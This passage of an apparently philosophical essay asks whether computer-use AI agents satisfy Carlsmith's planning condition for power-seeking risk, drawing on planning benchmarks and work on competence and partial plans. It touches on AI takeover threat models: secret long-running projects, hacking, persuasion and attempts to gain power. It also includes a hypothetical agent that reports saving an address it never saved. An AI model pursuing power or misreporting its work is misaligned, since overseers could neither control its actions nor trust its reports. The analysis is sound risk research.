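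Carlsmith doesn't draw this conclusion. The third premise is true for now, but the best agents complete most short desktop tasks, so the argument could show at most that they plan in some environments but not others.

The second premise is weaker, because people also execute plans that fail. Someone who books a flight, packs, and gets stuck at the airport in a storm has still acted on a plan. "Executes" could mean only that the plan determines what the system tries to do, or it could mean that the system compares each result with the intended one and adjusts.

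Either of these readings fits Carlsmith's text better than a requirement to succeed. Carlsmith intends the condition to pick out the kind of goal-directed thinking that would make power useful to a system. He allows that a system may qualify even if it can only answer questions, and that a system may plan for a single action. He does exclude systems that merely generate plans, but for reasons unrelated to skill.

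AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods. Carlsmith still leaves open whether it chooses its actions in light of their long-term consequences, which implies that successful execution doesn't settle whether a system is planning agentically.

Success still matters indirectly, because Carlsmith's standard is whether we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a planner. If an agent aims for the Save button and clicks slightly to one side of it, its goal still explains the click, but if its clicks land all over the screen, its goal explains very little and the agent starts to resemble Carlsmith's randomly twitching robot.

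### When a missed click hides a good plan

Babies drop their favourite toys, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps because they have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected things to fall.

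Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to argue for fairer tests of machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves on a particular occasion. A failure is evidence of missing competence only if nothing more superficial explains it.

This is a good defence of the agents of 2024. The same planning models completed more tasks when people or a specialised model did the pointing. As in the puppet shows, researchers removed the need for motor control and revealed an ability that the ordinary test had hidden.

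The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf similarly warn against overlooking auxiliary factors when judging language models, such as demands of a test that have little to do with the ability in question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model understands that people can have false beliefs. The model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer. For a computer-use agent, a screenshot that the harness has shrunk too far could be an auxiliary factor.

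Millière and Rathkopf also object to holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. The students who tried the original OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its tasks, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't plan.

But Firestone concludes that we can be more confident an ability is missing if it still doesn't appear after an obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

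Computer-use agents also fail when researchers remove the need to point at things on the screen. GPT-5.4 failed about a third of OSWorld's tasks even when it could press buttons through the accessibility tree. An experiment without any screen shows more clearly why agents might fail.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning problems written in plain English. In one version, the model wrote out a complete plan. In the other, it acted through simple commands and could ask to see the current state at any time. A program checked every action and ended the attempt if an action broke the rules.

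In principle, the second version was no harder. If the shortest solution took 10 steps, the agent had 30 calls to the environment. It could read the problem in 4 calls, work out a full plan privately, carry it out in 10 and submit the result in 1, for a total of 15. Checking the state before each step would raise the total to only 25.

Every model did worse when it had to act than when it wrote a complete plan. On solvable problems, the best success rate was 78% for complete plans and 40% for acting. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an action that the rules didn't allow.

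Misplaced clicks can't explain this, because there was nothing to click. The models could write plans but didn't use them well when acting. This is a worse problem for Carlsmith's condition than misplaced clicks, since a plan that doesn't guide action is like the business plan that Carlsmith excludes. The 40% may understate what agents can do in ordinary software, though, where a wrong click usually doesn't end the task. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also small and old.

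### Does losing track count?

The competence defence is weaker when an agent forgets or misunderstands what has happened, such as when it believes it has saved an address but hasn't. Carlsmith's condition requires plans to rest on a model of the world, and keeping track of the current state is part of having one.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether such errors come before bad actions. Their agents solved artificial puzzles, such as moving objects between rooms and containers, while keeping a written record of where everything was. A simulator tracked the true state, so the researchers could check the record against it at every step. In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 things to track and always failed when it had 20 or more.

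The researchers then looked at failed runs near the point where success rates collapsed. In 71% to 78% of them, depending on the puzzle and model, the record became unreliable before the agent's first invalid action, typically by two steps. In nearly all the rest, both happened at the same step. The invalid action came first in at most 3%.

This order partly results from the design, because the agent chose its actions by reading the record. But the agent could still have chosen badly from an accurate record, and it seldom did. In these runs, the planning went wrong mainly because the model of the world was wrong. Both language models were small, so stronger agents may be able to track much more.

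One could reply that forgetting is just another performance constraint. English speakers get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, and Firestone attributes this to limited working memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. Similarly, an agent that forgets a price by step 300 may be a competent planner with a poor memory.

This reply is partly right. Some models completed many more phone tasks once they had a better-organised memory, so the old memory had been hiding some of their ability. But memory is harder to separate from planning than from grammar. A speaker can take time to work out a complicated sentence with pen and paper, while an agent carrying out a 300-step plan has to know where it is in the plan to choose the next step. An external memory helps only if the agent records the right facts and consults them.

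An agent can plan with an inaccurate model of the world, just as someone who follows an old map to a closed road has still planned the journey. Carlsmith requires a reasonably accurate model only for strategic awareness, and only of the effects of gaining and keeping power. An agent that rejects a $1,500 laptop because it missed the new spending limit is therefore still planning, but from an outdated belief. The case against agentic planning is stronger when an agent ignores what it sees, because knowing its goal and information then no longer helps predict what it will do.

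### Plans that start incomplete

Nobody can write a full plan for using a website they have never seen. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that human plans are typically partial. Someone may decide to fly to San Francisco on Friday without deciding how to get to the airport. The decision gives them a problem to solve later, and it rules out a Friday meeting in New York. It also has a kind of inertia, in that they will stick to it unless they have a reason to reconsider.

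The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) argues that people use plans as resources while acting, but that plans don't determine the action in detail. A canoeist can study a set of rapids and choose a route, but getting through them depends on responding to the water. Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which compared their actions with a built-in plan for the job. The system could detect only some of what they did, so when they misunderstood an instruction, it could carry on as though they were following the plan.

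Neither book is about computer-use agents, but together they suggest that when an agent can't see its whole environment, it has to do most of its planning while it acts. The opening list of steps is then only a small sample of that planning. An agent that can't revise the list when the situation changes is failing at planning, even if the list was excellent.

Two results support this. GPT-5-nano failed most of its tasks even with human-written plans. Replanning helped Plan-and-Act's untrained executor as much as better initial plans did.

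A short opening plan therefore isn't a sign of weak planning. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes conservative reasoning, in which an agent plans only as far as verified information allows, from aggressive reasoning, in which it guesses the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal. In the address task, a conservative agent might plan to open the account menu and then see what it contains. An aggressive agent would list every step through to Save. Its later steps would depend on guesses about the shop, even though the longer list looks more impressive.

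Bratman's account also helps distinguish good revisions from bad ones. A planner should normally change the means before it gives up the end. The Plan-and-Act planner gave up part of the end when it settled for any library near Carnegie Mellon University. Starting over at every difficulty and repeating the same click are opposite ways for an agent to manage its commitments badly.

The argument also weakens the strict reading of "executes." If Suchman is right, people's plans don't determine every movement they make in carrying them out. A condition that required this would exclude the people planning trips in Carlsmith's central example.

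### Is the plan only a recalled script?

An agent might complete a task without planning, by repeating instructions it has seen many times. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models mostly retrieve approximate plans. Its best evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the actions and objects had misleading names, it solved one. Claude 3 Opus fell from 356 to none. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because the underlying puzzle is the same.

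Kambhampati and colleagues divide planning into knowing what steps exist and assembling them so that they don't interfere with each other. They think people often credit models with being able to assemble steps after seeing only that they know them. A wedding plan that mentions a venue and invitations can look complete even if nobody has checked whether the guests will fit in the venue. Similarly, "Open your account, choose Addresses, edit, save" can look complete but doesn't account for a checkbox that also changes the billing address.

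If this view is right, even a very reliable agent could fail Carlsmith's condition, because it wouldn't be choosing actions based on their expected outcomes. But newer results make the view much less plausible as a general claim about language models.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 newly generated problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld and a delivery task, and checked every plan with software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini solved 231, but GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, so names mattered more for some models than for others.

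Renaming doesn't fully rule out recall. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. The table compares those four with the four it never recognised.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four domains it often recognised | 104 | 97 |
| Four domains it never recognised | 141 | 134 |

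It lost seven problems in each group. If it had relied mainly on recognising familiar puzzles, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise. Some of its methods were still familiar. In Blocksworld, for example, it often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. A person who used this method on a new arrangement would still be planning.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) casts some doubt on models' planning ability. Its questions test separate parts of planning, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state, and with a few exceptions the models scored below 65%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gemini's results, because different models may have taken the two tests and planning may involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities, based on 1,040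 questions from the same benchmark.

Gemini also received a complete description of the rules and the starting situation, while a computer-use agent at an online shop has to discover both. Its results show that at least one language model can assemble a valid plan from unfamiliar parts, but they don't show that an agent will do so from what it sees on a screen.

To test whether an agent is planning or following a recalled script, researchers could build an online shop with meaningless labels, such as "Brill" in place of "Save", and a help page that explains them. They could also change a rule so that Save discards a new address unless the user has pressed Lock first, and post a notice explaining this. An agent following a recalled script would press Save and lose the address, while one that used the notice to predict the outcome would press Lock first. Researchers should also test people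 on the same shop, since they might press Save out of habit too.

Without such a test, individual runs give only hints. GPT-5.5's way around the moving pop-up relied on commands hidden in the site's code, which ordinary instructions for booking a hotel are unlikely to mention. The model might have combined familiar programming techniques, but much of planning is combining known steps to suit a new obstacle.

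### Two agents that miss the same button

Suppose two agents write the same sensible plan for the address task, fill in the form correctly, and click just below the Save button. The first agent sees that the form is still open. It zooms in and clicks again but misses, so it moves to the button with the Tab key and presses Enter. It then opens the address list to check both addresses. The second agent clicks the same spot five times and reports that it has saved the new address.

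| | Tries another route | Repeats the click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes the task | Yes | No |
| Starts by following the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the failed click | Yes | No |
| Checks before reporting | Yes | No |
| Becomes harder to predict from its goal after the miss | No | Yes |

The first agent has poor aim but seems to be a planner. It keeps the goal, uses what it sees to reject one method, and chooses another that should have the same effect. The second agent's opening plan is just as good, but there is little sign that it chose its last four clicks because of what it expected them to do.

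One run wouldn't settle the question. The second agent may have received an old screenshot that showed a confirmation message, in which case its report was reasonable and the harness was at fault. The first agent may have learned a fixed habit of trying the keyboard whenever a click fails. Researchers could test this by disabling the keyboard and seeing whether the agent finds another method.

The agents' behaviour under such changes would be more informative than their explanations. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a model's written reasoning barely affected its performance. The second agent could write "The click failed, so I will try another method" and then click the same spot.

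A real agent can behave like both. GPT-5.5 found a way around the pop-up, but it usually ended its incomplete OSWorld 2.0 runs because it mistakenly treated the task as finished.

This mixture makes more sense if agentic planning comes in degrees. Carlsmith describes similarity to human planning as a spectrum with several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the plans and models are. Humans don't plan everything either; pulling a hand away from a hot stove is closer to a reflex than to planning a trip. The same agent could therefore plan its actions in a familiar online shop but rely almost entirely on habit in a design program.

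How well an agent plans depends on the length of the task as well as its familiarity. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning tends to favour actions that look good immediately, which works over short stretches but fails when early choices have delayed effects. An agent may therefore plan competently for ten steps but poorly for three hundred.

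Other philosophical work is quicker to call such systems planners. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents as "full-fledged planning agents". Its main example is a simulated town whose characters use a language model to write and revise a plan for each day. But a program can require a model to write a plan without ensuring that the plan affects what happens next. By Carlsmith's standard, the characters count as planners only if treating them that way helps predict what they do.

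A flexible standard lets researchers explain away almost any failure by saying that the agent isn't a planner in that domain. To avoid this, they would have to name in advance the domains where they expect an agent to plan, and then test it on new tasks in those domains.

### What this means for the risk argument

On the strict reading, poor execution is somewhat reassuring. If an agent can't carry out long plans on a computer screen, the argument about power-seeking doesn't yet apply to it there. But the same model might be able to carry out such plans through another interface.

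A system can do much of the work Carlsmith has in mind, such as hacking and persuasion, with code and text, and agents already switch to code when it suits the task. Poor mouse control is therefore very little reassurance about a model that can also run programs, except where a graphical interface is the only means of access.

If clicking is the only problem, the gap between planning and execution could also close quickly, because developers can improve clicking without changing the planner. Jedi, a small pointing model, improved GPT-4o's clicking this way in 2025, and the leading models have since closed most of the gap.

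Trouble with tracking state and replanning is somewhat more reassuring, because it persists when the model works through code instead of a screen. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested had no screen and still took actions that the rules didn't allow. A system that loses track of a spending limit during an afternoon's work would probably struggle to carry out a secret project lasting months. But this may not stay true for long, since agents are quickly getting better at long tasks.

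This kind of failure bears more on whether an attempt to gain power would succeed than on whether a system might make one. Carlsmith treats these as separate steps in the argument. A poor planner could still try and fail, which would at least give people a chance to notice.

If the recalled-script view were right, a system would only repeat scripts it had learned. It wouldn't work out for itself that power is useful for its goal, so the general reason to expect power-seeking wouldn't apply. It could still do harm, because those scripts may include ways of breaking into computers or deceiving people. Since at least one model can now solve unfamiliar planning problems, it would be unwise to rely on this view for safety.

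A computer-use agent can meet the planning condition without being dangerous in Carlsmith's sense. The condition is broad enough that Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars meet it. His argument also requires advanced capability, strategic awareness and objectives that lead the system to seek power in ways nobody intended. An agent that overwrites a billing address by mistake has malfunctioned, but it won't resist when the customer changes the address back.
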